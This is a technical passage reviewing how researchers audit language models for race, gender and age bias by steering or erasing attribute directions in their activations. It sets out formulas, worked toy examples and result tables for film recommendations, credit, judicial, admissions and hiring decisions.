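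If the model simply added the two, a and b would both be 1. For race and gender in Llama, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of attributes, the reconstruction error was about 35% of the length of the mixed difference. It was about 56% with only the better of the two single differences, so the activations carried information from both cues. Using single differences from another conversation raised the error to about 90%.

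The recommendations changed less than this would suggest. In the three models where Yan and colleagues made the comparison, the change in plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes from each attribute's cues alone. The five-film lists limit the possible change. If race cues alone replaced three films and gender cues alone replaced three, both together could replace at most five. Consistent with this limit, Llama's lists with more race-associated films usually had fewer gender-associated ones. The later layers might also respond non-additively to the combined signal, and the experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

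The effect of one attribute sometimes depended on another. In Llama, cues that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed to be a woman, but by 10 points when the user seemed to be a man. An audit that tested race and gender separately would miss this difference. Such interactions were rare, though, and only 12 of 405 remained significant after correction.

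### Erasing the signal or asking the model to ignore it

If the internal difference produces the change in recommendations, erasing it should reduce the change. Yan and colleagues averaged the difference for each attribute into one direction and erased that direction while Llama, Mistral and Qwen3-8B wrote their lists. They compared this with telling the models in the prompt to ignore demographics.

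Erasure at a strength of 1 removes exactly the part of the activations that lies along the direction. A strength of 5, the highest the researchers tried, reverses that part and makes it four times as large. By the plot measure, erasure at its best strength reduced the effect of the cues in 15 of 18 tests and did at least as well as the instruction in 16. But at a strength of 5, erasing even a random direction changed the plots, so this measure partly reflects general disruption.

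The count of group-associated films is a more specific measure. The table shows the percentage-point change in these films' share of the list for conversations with both race and gender cues. A change of −20 would mean one fewer group-associated film in a list of five.

| Model | Attribute | Erasure, best strength | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Race | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | +1.4 | −7.6 |
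| Mistral-7B | Race | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender | −0.2 | +1.1 |

Erasure significantly reduced the share in seven of the 18 tests. It did better than the instruction in all six tests of Qwen3-8B but in only two of the six for Llama, where the instruction worked better for gender and age. The comparison also favours erasure because it uses the best of several erasure strengths but only one instruction. The results therefore don't support the claim that erasure generally works better than instructing the model.

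The tests at a strength of 1 give cleaner evidence that the direction affects the recommendations. In Qwen3-8B, with race and age cues, exact erasure lowered the share of race-associated films by 6.0 percentage points, while a change of the same size in a random direction raised it by 0.9 points. The effect is therefore specific to the direction but small, at less than a third of a film per list.

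Erasing one attribute sometimes affected another. In Mistral, the share of gender-associated films fell by 16.9 points while the share of race-associated films hardly changed. In Qwen3-8B, erasing race at a higher strength lowered the share of race-associated films by 13.0 points and the share of age-associated films by 10.4 points. Yan and colleagues point out that suppressing age could also remove helpful tailoring, such as recommending suitable films for a child.

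### What real users talk about

Every message in the cued conversations contained a cue. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues looked for effects in conversations with real people, from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset. At the end of each conversation, they added questions about salaries, government benefits, medical care, law and politics, 50 on each subject. One question was what starting salary to request for a public relations job, given a degree and five years of experience. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

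Many differences between demographic groups were statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart was $342 on average and $883 at most. On the other subjects, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two questions in 50. By comparison, the salaries recommended in two individual conversations could differ by $20,000.

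The researchers then used regressions to test how well the user's demographics, the emotions and readability of the text, and the topic of the conversation predicted the answers. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. In Llama, for example, a conversation about luxury travel raised the recommended salary and one about budgeting or looking for work lowered it, even though the job and qualifications in the question were the same.

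Topics can act as proxies for demographics because groups differ in what they discuss. Younger users in PRISM talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Users in Europe and the Americas were more likely to talk about pets, and models more often told users who talked about pets to see a doctor about the same symptoms. A model can therefore give one group less favourable advice without inferring who belongs to it. Erasing age from the activations might not close such a gap. Telling models not to rely on the user's characteristics reduced the disparities only for political questions.

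The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A change of topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, and a change of group adds $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains even when the topic and group are the same, probably because PRISM's 22 topics are broad and two conversations on one topic can have little in common.

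Adding topic to the regressions typically reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 15%, so most of their small influence remained. The questions were also unrelated to the conversations before them, which may not reflect how people seek advice.

### Telling topic from identity

Suppose a chatbot remembers that a user boxes, and it recommends engineering over nursing. An auditor can test whether it responded to the sport or to an inferred gender by varying the two separately. Men and women who state their gender would each mention boxing in one conversation and dance in another. The model is responding to the topic if its advice changes with the activity for both genders, and to identity if its advice changes with the stated gender for both activities. It may do both, so the auditor should estimate the two effects together.

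Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández came close to this design with conversations that contradicted the user's stated identity. Gemma's advice mentioned the stereotyped gender, which the user had not claimed, so the model did more than continue a conversation about clothes. Llama's story with Korean food and K-pop, written after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, is weaker evidence because it could follow from that content alone.

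The auditor can also attribute the interest to someone other than the user. "My brother boxes" keeps the topic but is much weaker evidence of the user's gender than "I box". If both sentences have the same effect on the advice, an inferred user profile is unlikely to be the cause.

An auditor with access to the weights can leave the conversation about boxing unchanged and erase the direction that represents the user's gender in the model's activations. If boxing then no longer affects the advice, its effect probably depended on the gender the model inferred. The direction should be learned from statements such as "I'm a woman", because a direction learned from stereotyped conversations would also encode their topics.

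Yan and colleagues tried a version of this test on conversations with race and gender cues. Erasing a race direction learned from stated identities reduced the cues' effect on the plots of the films Llama recommended by 0.056 on their distance scale, while erasing the direction learned from the cues reduced it by 0.086. This suggests that the cues and the stated identities influenced the recommendations partly in the same way. But they used the best strength for each direction, and their plot measure also responds to general disruption. Exact erasure and a count of group-associated films would make the test stronger.

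## Steering an attribute to test whether a decision depends on it

Steering can also test decisions about third parties, such as loan applicants and defendants. Cyberey and colleagues built a complete audit around steering, with a sensitivity score that measures how much a decision changes for each unit of steering along an attribute's direction. They compared these scores with paired-input tests of the same models on four simulated decisions. In two of the four, steering usually indicated more bias than the paired-input tests did. Whether the extra bias is real depends on what the direction represents and how the scores are scaled.

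### Setting the requirement and neutralising the cue

The auditor first describes how the model will be used, then states how its output should respond to each attribute. The output should either stay the same when the attribute changes (invariance), as with gender in a credit decision, or change with it (dependence), as with grades in college admissions. The audits by Cyberey and colleagues test invariance to gender and race.

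Next, the auditor writes a template for the decision and removes cues to the attribute, so that the steering supplies it instead of the text. In the credit task, the line for the applicant's gender reads "unknown". In the medical task, neutral words replace "man" and "woman". Some cues have to stay. The judicial prompt still contains the dialect because the defendant's own words are the only evidence. A credit file lists marital status and occupation, which may hint at gender.

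### Finding the direction

To find the direction, the researchers used a method from their earlier paper, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025). It doesn't need labelled data, because the model's own answers sort the texts. The researcher shows the model a sentence, asks which gender it describes, and starts the answer with words such as "The gender mentioned is". The disparity score for the sentence is

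s = P(female) − P(male)

where P(female) is the total probability of words such as "she", "woman" and "girl" coming next, and P(male) is the total for the male equivalents. If these are 0.80 and 0.05, s is 0.75. Sentences with scores above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral.

At each layer, the researcher averages the activations of the neutral sentences to get a reference point, n. For the female group, the researcher then calculates

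a = Σ s(h − n) / Σ s

where h is the list of activations at a sentence's last token and the sums run over the group's sentences. Sentences with a clearer gender therefore count for more. The same formula gives an average for the male group. The researcher scales both averages to the same length and subtracts the male one from the female one, which gives the direction for that layer.

To choose a layer, the researcher measures how far the activations of new sentences lie along the direction, a distance called the projection. If the direction is good, a sentence's projection has the same sign as its disparity score. The researcher keeps the layer with the smallest error on this test, excluding the 5% of layers closest to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between projections and disparity scores was 0.98, compared with 0.84 when the direction was computed by the standard method, as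 the difference between group averages. In Ministral 8B, the correlation was 0.95 with both methods.

A high correlation shows that the direction tracks the model's answers to questions about gender. But the model may not use that direction when it judges a loan application without being asked about gender.

The first paper tested only gender, but the published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the method also works for racial bias. For the gender direction in the audit, Cyberey and colleagues used sentences ChatGPT had written around gender stereotypes. For race, they used texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in the English that White Americans commonly speak. Some were AAVE tweets that people had translated into the other dialect, and others were instructions that a machine had translated into AAVE.

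### Steering from a neutral point

Two files may already differ in how much gender signal they carry. If the auditor simply added the same amount to both, they would end up at different points along the direction. Cyberey and colleagues therefore remove the existing signal first. With v as the direction, scaled to length 1, the projection of a file's activations h is

ρ = (h − n) · v

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The steered activations are

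h′ = h − ρv + λkv

Subtracting ρv moves the file to its neutral point, where it has no projection along the direction. The last term then adds the attribute at strength λ. For gender, λ runs from −1 (male) to 1 (female), and for race, from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). The researchers used steps of 0.2, which gives eleven strengths. They steered a single layer at every token, including the tokens the model generated.

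The factor k sets the size of one unit of λ for each model:

k = (ρ₊ − ρ₋) / (s₊ − s₋)

For gender, ρ₊ and s₊ are the 90th percentiles of the projections and disparity scores among sentences that the model classifies as female. The corresponding low values, ρ₋ and s₋, are the 10th percentiles among sentences it classifies as male. Moving one unit of λ along the direction therefore corresponds to a change of 1 in the disparity score.

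In the small mortgage model, the activations are (4, 1) for Emily Walsh and (2, 3) for Lakisha Washington. Their midpoint, (3, 2), can serve as the neutral reference. The race direction, scaled to length 1, is about (−0.71, 0.71), and the activations' projections onto it, measured from the reference, are −1.41 and 1.41. If the disparity scores are −1 and 1, then k = 2.83 / 2 = 1.41, and kv is (−1, 1). Subtracting each projection moves both activations to (3, 2). Steering then restores Emily Walsh's activation, (4, 1), at λ = −1 and Lakisha Washington's, (2, 3), at λ = 1.

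### Fitting the slope

The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line through the steered outputs. In the small model, the rule 2x + y gives scores of 9, 8 and 7 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, so the slope is −1. The rule x + y gives 5 each time and a slope of zero. In mathematical terms, the sensitivity score estimates a derivative:

S = ∇f(h₀) · kv

Here f is the remaining layers, h₀ is the file's neutral point, and ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each activation value. In practice, the researchers used linear regression to fit one line to the outputs for all files at all eleven strengths.

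A straight line fitted to the outputs can miss a curved response. Suppose the probability of a "Bad" credit rating is 30% at the neutral point and 40% at both ends. The fitted slope is zero, even though steering to either end raises the probability by ten percentage points. Averaging can also cancel out opposite slopes for different applicants, as nearly happened with the reversed decisions in the mortgage study. An auditor should therefore plot the outputs and report how much the slope varies between applicants.

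Starting from the neutral point can also be a problem. Cyberey and colleagues argue that it shifts the line up or down without changing the slope, which holds if the model's response is linear. If the response isn't linear, the slope near the neutral point may differ from the slope near the original file.

The reference point also comes from the sentences used to find the direction, so it may not be neutral in another task. In a 2025 paper, Cyberey and colleagues projected sentences with a missing pronoun onto a gender direction in the small model Qwen-1.8B. Most fell on the female side, including many for which a male pronoun was the model's more likely prediction. Moving the reference point to the average of a sample of the new sentences largely corrected this. An auditor can check for the same problem by seeing whether the projections of credit files with an unknown gender average near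 zero.

### Four simulated decisions

For the audit, Cyberey and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on every task, and also tested models specialised in law, finance and medicine.

| Task | Input | Outcome | Attribute | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial | 500 pairs of statements by defendants, in two dialects | Share convicted; share sentenced to death instead of life | Race | Saul-7B |
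| Credit | 1,000 profiles of German bank customers | Probability of a "Bad" rating | Gender | Fin-Llama3 |
| Admissions | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name | Probability of "Yes" | Gender, race | None |
| Medical | Exam questions about a patient | Probability of the correct answer | Gender, race | Med-Llama3 |

In the judicial task, the researchers ran every prompt five times on each model and counted the verdicts. In the other tasks, they used the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers.

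Both methods found little bias in admissions and medicine, where most differences were below 1 percentage point. The researchers included these tasks to check that steering doesn't indicate bias everywhere, and it didn't. The medical result could still miss bias, because it measures average accuracy, and gains on some questions could offset losses on others.

Steering did not always give the larger figure. When the admissions prompt stated each applicant's race and gender as well as a first name, Qwen's probability of admitting applicants was 3.18 points higher for Black applicants than for White ones. The sensitivity score from steering was 0.88 with one race direction and 0.14 with another.

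The large disagreements came from the judicial and credit tasks. Changing the defendant's dialect raised Saul-7B's conviction rate by 2.91 points, but the model's sensitivity score for race was 19.66.

### One credit decision, several cues

Stating the applicant's gender had almost no effect on Llama 3.1, with the probability of a "Bad" rating 0.69 points lower for women than for men. The sensitivity score was −5.11, meaning each unit of steering towards "female" lowered the probability by about five points. Both results favour women, so if the steering result is right, the model is biased against men.

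The researchers then checked whether a change in the text could produce as large an effect. They removed the gender line from the profiles and added first names. For each name, they used US records to find the share of babies given it who were girls. When they used only the most strongly gendered names, those with a share close to 0% or 100%, the gap was −4.26. The gap shrank to −1.26 when they included every name that was at most 10% or at least 90% female, and to −0.54 when they left out only the names between 40% and 60%.

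| Model | Gender stated | Steering | Most gendered names | Names up to 10% or from 90% female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Qwen's figure for stated gender is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives it as −1.78.

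The best evidence for the method is that names, which are ordinary text, had an effect in the same direction as steering in all four models. Stating the gender had the opposite effect in Fin-Llama3, so an auditor who tested only stated gender would have concluded that this model slightly favours men, while names and steering both indicate that it favours women.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Llama's gap shrank by three points after a small change in how gendered the names were. Names given almost exclusively to one sex may also differ from other names in popularity or ethnic origin. In Qwen, the most gendered names had no larger effect than the wider set.

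### A slope is not a group difference

Cyberey and colleagues compare sensitivity scores directly with gaps between groups, but the scores and gaps are on different scales. In the small model, the rule 2x + y gives a gap of −2 between the two names but a slope of −1, because the applications are two units of λ apart and the slope is the change per unit.

For Llama's credit decisions, steering from −1 to 1 should therefore change the probability by about 2 × (−5.11) = −10.2 points if the response is linear. The most gendered names changed it by −4.26 points, less than half as much. For Fin-Llama3, the names had a quarter of the effect of steering across the full range.

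Doubling the score isn't always the right correction, because k depends on the disparity scores. If those had been −0.5 and 0.5 in the small model, k would have been twice as large. Steering at full strength would then have overshot to (5, 0) and (1, 4), with scores of 10 and 6. The slope would have been −2, the same as the gap. In general, if the responses are straight,

gap between clearly female and clearly male texts ≈ S × (s₊ − s₋)

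In the 2025 paper, most models' disparity scores clustered around −1, 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is then close to 2, and doubling is about right for texts with an obvious gender.

Names can be weaker signals than such texts, so a fair comparison would use the names' own projections. Suppose, as an invented example, that the women's names had an average projection of 0.4k and the men's names −0.4k. The steering result would then predict a gap of 0.8 × (−5.11) = −4.1 points. An auditor can measure the real projections, as Cyberey and colleagues did with a separate prompt about each name's gender. Their projections correlated with the share of girls at 0.70 to 0.82. They used the projections to show that the direction responds to names, but not to convert the scores.

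Even after this conversion, steering sets the attribute to the same level at every token, including the loan amount and the instructions to the model. A name in one line of a file is unlikely to affect the activations so uniformly, so steering may produce activations that no real loan application would.

### Checking the other variables

Steering could also disrupt the model's use of financial information. To test for this, the researchers calculated how much each variable in the credit file contributes to the output, using the first-order Sobol' index:

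Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the output, xᵢ is a variable such as credit history, and E[y | xᵢ] is the average output for each value of that variable. Suppose half the applicants have a good history and an average "Bad" probability of 20%, while the other half have a poor history and an average of 40%. The variance of those two averages is 100. If the variance of all the outputs is 300, the index is 0.33, so credit history accounts for a third of the variance in the outputs.

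Across the five most influential variables in each of the four models, steering changed each index by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating the gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. In Llama, the index for credit history rose to 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with names. The changes were somewhat larger in the admissions task, where the index for grades in Ministral fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59.

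This is good evidence that steering left the model able to use the rest of the file. It is weaker evidence that the direction contains only gender, though Cyberey and colleagues also interpret it that way. If the gender direction included a little credit risk, steering along it might add three percentage points to every applicant's probability of a "Bad" rating. That uniform shift would leave both variances unchanged, so the index would not detect the problem. The researchers also calculated the credit indices only for strengths from 0 to 1, the female half of the range, and did not report this check for the judicial task.

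### Conflicting results on convictions

In the judicial task, Cyberey and colleagues ran the paired-input test in two ways, either changing the defendant's dialect or naming the defendant's race, with wording such as "a black man" in place of a pronoun. They also steered with two directions, the dialect direction and one from RacialIdentity, a collection whose contributors wrote one text as themselves and another from the perspective of a different race. The table gives the results for convictions in percentage points. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, or when steering towards "Black".

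| Model | Dialect changed | Race named | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Naming a defendant's race made all four models convict Black defendants less often than White ones, while steering towards "Black" made all four convict more often. The death-penalty results were smaller and less consistent. In Ministral, for example, naming the race and steering both pointed to more death sentences for Black defendants.

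The researchers take the conflict as evidence that paired-input tests are unreliable, because the two text cues gave very different results while the effects of the two directions on convictions always had matching signs. They also found that the models often associated a sentence with a different race from the dataset's label. Changing the dialect may not have changed the race the model associated with the text, which they think explains why the results for the two text cues differed. Their own method should be less affected by this problem because it groups sentences by the model's answers.

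Agreement between two directions shows that the result is repeatable, but both could share the same fault. In the credit task, real names provided a further check by moving the decisions the same way as steering. The judicial task has no such support for the three general models. Changing the dialect and naming the race both led them to convict Black defendants less often, although the difference for dialect was small. Only Saul-7B's response to dialect had the same sign as steering.

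Naming the race also has a real effect on the models' decisions. A court that used Llama with files stating each defendant's race could expect a gap like the one in the test, in the opposite direction from what the sensitivity score predicts. One possible cause is that developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions a protected group. Both results could then be correct, because stating the race would trigger this caution and steering would bypass it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

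### What a dialect direction may carry

The race direction may also encode attributes other than race. Texts in the two dialects may differ in formality, slang and tone, which could affect a verdict when the defendant's words are the only evidence.

The datasets pair each sentence with a translation, which should keep the content the same. But the extraction method sorts the sentences by the model's guesses instead of subtracting one member of each pair from the other. Suppose the model guesses "Black" more often for angry sentences in either dialect. Anger would then become part of the direction, and steering along it would make any defendant seem angrier. That could raise convictions for speakers of both dialects, which is the pattern Cyberey and colleagues found. It would also explain how a direction from dialect data can raise convictions in three models that convict slightly less often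 when the dialect itself changes. A bias against people the model perceives as Black would produce the same pattern, so these results can't show which explanation is correct.

The second direction is some evidence against the rival explanation, because the RacialIdentity texts weren't chosen for dialect. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.68 and 0.84 in the three general models, and the sensitivity scores were close. However, the collection includes people's portrayals of races other than their own, which may rely on stereotypes or imitate a dialect. The two directions could therefore have race, a stereotype of it, or a style of writing in common.

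Saul-7B's results are the least stable. Its score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second direction. Cyberey and colleagues say this is probably because the two directions came from different layers and had different scales. The sign stayed the same, but an auditor can't use either figure alone to measure how biased the model is. In the admissions task, Llama's race score changed sign, from −0.15 to 0.25, although both values are small.

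Gender directions agreed better, with cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.97. Switching between the two directions changed Llama's credit score only from −5.11 to −4.82, but it changed Ministral's from −2.36 to −0.93, so similar directions don't guarantee similar scores.

The choice of data also matters when researchers use steering to reduce bias. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built directions for eight attributes from part of BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotyped answers. Steering improved the models' results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third. The tests may differ in how much improvement is possible, but a direction that works well on the data it came from can have little effect elsewhere.

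The data also determine whose attribute the direction represents. The gender sentences describe a third person, while the dialect texts are in the first person, so the race direction may represent the writer's race. In the judicial prompt, the defendant's statement is inside a user's request. Because steering changes every token, it might alter the model's estimate of the user's race as well as the defendant's. An auditor could steer only the statement's tokens and see whether the effect remains.

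More controls would help separate race from style. The auditor could build a formality direction from formal and informal sentences in a single dialect, then check whether steering along it also raises convictions. If it does, the auditor can subtract the formality component from the race direction and steer again. The auditor could also compare the results with those from a direction built from plain statements such as "I am Black." Steering the same distance in random directions would show how much the outputs change from disruption alone. Cyberey and colleagues report no random-direction control, and Yan and colleagues found that random changes can affect a model's recommendations.

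### Choosing a threshold

A model meets the invariance requirement if the absolute value of its sensitivity score is at most a threshold, ε. Cyberey and colleagues don't give a value for ε, so their scores measure how strongly the outputs respond to steering but don't determine whether a model passes. The result can depend on both the threshold and the direction used for steering. With a threshold of 5 points, Llama fails the credit audit with the first gender direction and passes with the second. Saul-7B also fails the conviction audit with one race direction and passes with the other.

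The threshold should at least exceed the scores that come from random directions and sampling noise. For example, if 95% of random directions scored below 1.5 points, a score of 1 would not be evidence of bias. The auditor also needs a confidence interval for the score, calculated by resampling whole files instead of single outputs, because the eleven outputs for one file are not independent.

Above that minimum, the threshold depends on how much harm a shift would do. If a bank rejects everyone whose "Bad" probability exceeds 50%, the auditor can count the applicants who cross that cut-off as λ moves across its range. The same slope changes more decisions when more applicants are close to the cut-off. The auditor could also compare the effect of gender with that of a legitimate factor, such as a late payment.

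The range of λ in this count should match the variation in the files the model will receive. If the gender cues in a bank's real applications move the activations by only 0.3 units, Llama's slope of −5.11 implies a change of about 1.5 points. Counting rejections from −1 to 1 would then overstate the effect on the bank's customers. The auditor should measure this range and set the threshold before calculating any scores, because someone who has seen the scores could easily pick a threshold that gives the verdict they prefer.

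## Erasing an attribute and measuring the decisions again

Steering adds an attribute to the activations, sometimes in larger amounts than any real file would. An auditor can also erase the attribute and measure the decisions again. If the gap between Black and White applicants shrinks when the auditor erases race but stays the same when they erase a comparable random direction, the gap depended on the race direction.

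### Why the test needs a random direction

Almost any change to a network's activations makes its output worse, so a change in the output proves little by itself. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore added a control in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Then they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random, and measured again. The table shows three of their six properties.

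| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words right, before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech, because erasing them did far more damage than the random removal. A probe could also detect where phrases start, but erasing that information did no harm, so the model wasn't using it at that point. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure.

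The last row is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model uses grammatical roles, but the control, which removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random, damaged the model almost as much as erasing those roles did. That leaves little room to detect an effect specific to grammatical roles.

A loan decision may have no right answer, so the auditor compares the gap in decisions between groups before and after erasure. Suppose the gap is 6 points, erasing race reduces it to 1, and erasing each of 100 random directions leaves it between 5.5 and 6.4. Then about 5 points of the gap depend on the race direction.

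The random change should also be as large as the change made by erasing the race direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of the activations' squared length, so erasing it changes almost nothing, while the race direction may account for much more. Unless the auditor scales the random change to the same length, any direction that accounts for a sizeable share of the activations could look important.

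### What the erasure methods guarantee

Elazar and colleagues erased properties by iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. The researcher trains a linear probe for the attribute, scales its weights to length 1 to get a direction w, and removes that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − (x · w)w

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions also predict the attribute to some extent. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common group. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

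Every round also removes other information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 rounds removed 360 of BERT's dimensions but did not fully hide parts of speech from a linear classifier. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions and hid parts of speech completely. It gives every group the same average activations, which the paper proves is necessary and sufficient to stop any linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activations, so groups with the same average activations also get the same average score.

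For two groups, their formula reduces to

x′ = x − cd, where c = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. The factor c measures how far x lies towards one group, and gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. The edit moves every activation parallel to the line between the two group averages. Of all linear edits that achieve the guarantee, it changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

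The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the edit. The averages may differ slightly on new files. The edit also applies to only one layer, and later layers may still compute the attribute from information the edit missed. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase layer by layer, fitting each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits.

They used this procedure to test how much language models rely on parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a prediction error of 0.69 bits per byte, and random erasure left it unchanged. The error rose to 1.73 with their method and to 3.24 with an older one that doesn't allow for correlations between the numbers in the model's representations. An auditor using only the older method would have greatly overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

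A single projection can sometimes replace many rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the group averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

### Moving every activation to the midpoint

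Karvonen and Marks applied erasure to the interview decisions that had become biased when the prompts included realistic company details. They took the race and gender directions from 116 invented decision scenarios, separate from the résumés.

At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group over all tokens, giving r₊ and r₋. They divided the difference between the averages, number by number, by the standard deviation of the activations, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction u. The target b is halfway between the two groups' projections:

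b = (r₊ · u + r₋ · u) / 2

While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation v to that target:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

They applied this at every token and layer, for race and gender together.

Suppose the activations contain two numbers with equal standard deviations, and their averages are (4, 1) for White-associated names and (2, 3) for Black-associated ones. Then u is about (0.71, −0.71), the averages project onto u at 2.12 and −0.71, and the target b is 0.71. A strong applicant has activations of (6, 2) under a White-associated name and (4, 4) under a Black-associated one. The first projects to 2.83, which is 2.12 above the target, so the edit subtracts 2.12u and gives (4.5, 3.5). The second projects to 0, which is 0.71 below the target, so the edit adds 0.71u and also gives (4.5, 3.5). Under the scoring rule 2x + y, the applicant's scores change from 14 and 12 to 12.5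 each.

The simpler option is to set the projection to zero. In early trials this worked for two of the four models but left the two Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that these models' unusually large activations are the cause. For example, if the two groups had average projections of 52 and 50, the attribute would account for a difference of only 2. The midpoint edit would move each average by 1, but setting the projection to zero would move them by 52 and 50, removing a large component that both groups share.

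Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of u so that it no longer points from one average to the other. If the second number in the example varied four times as much as the first, u would be about (0.97, −0.24). The edit would make the projections along u equal, but the averages would still be 1.46 apart, compared with 2.83 before. A linear probe might still recover race from the edited activations, so the guarantee from *LEACE* doesn't apply, and the evidence for this edit has to come from its effect on decisions.

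### Results on real résumés

Before the edit, the racial gap reached 11 points with Meta's company description. Afterwards, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. This also held for race and gender with General Motors' description and the instruction to accept only the top 10%.

The most informative test used the résumés that signalled race only through a college. From the outputs alone, it was unclear whether the models were responding to race or to the college's prestige. The race direction came from scenarios in which names signalled the group, so it had no obvious connection to the prestige of Howard or Georgetown, but erasing it reduced the gap to below 2.5 points. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. Erasing a matched random direction for comparison would have made the evidence stronger, because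 their main comparison is only between the edited model and the original.

They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check for damage to the models' general abilities. The table also shows how often each model selected candidates for interviews under the realistic prompts, averaged over all groups.

| Model | Exam score, before | After | Change | Interview rate, before | After |
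|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

No model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points with the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation seems incomplete for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising the rate for White candidates to match the rate for Black candidates would increase the average by half the gap, which is at most 6 points in this study. Correcting a gender gap could add to this, but the gender gaps were generally smaller. The edit probably also made this model more lenient toward candidates overall.

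### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got weaker results. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, fictional university and job applications. Each applicant's name suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

Instead of averaging activations, they trained a subspace, which is a set of directions that the researcher edits together. The method is called distributed alignment search. It takes two applications, s and t, and replaces the part of t's activations in the subspace with the corresponding part from s:

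H′ = (part of H(t) outside the subspace) + (part of H(s) inside it)

Training adjusts the subspace until this swap produces the decision the model would have made if t had carried the name from s. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, at the last token of a middle layer. In new applications, the swap produced the expected decision up to 85% of the time for Gemma and up to 72% for LLaMA.

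To measure bias, they took the standard deviation of the four decisions on each application, one per race, then averaged over applications and multiplied by 100. If a model accepts an applicant under three of the names and rejects the same applicant under the fourth, that application scores 43.3. Reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in a decision gap, but not in this measure.

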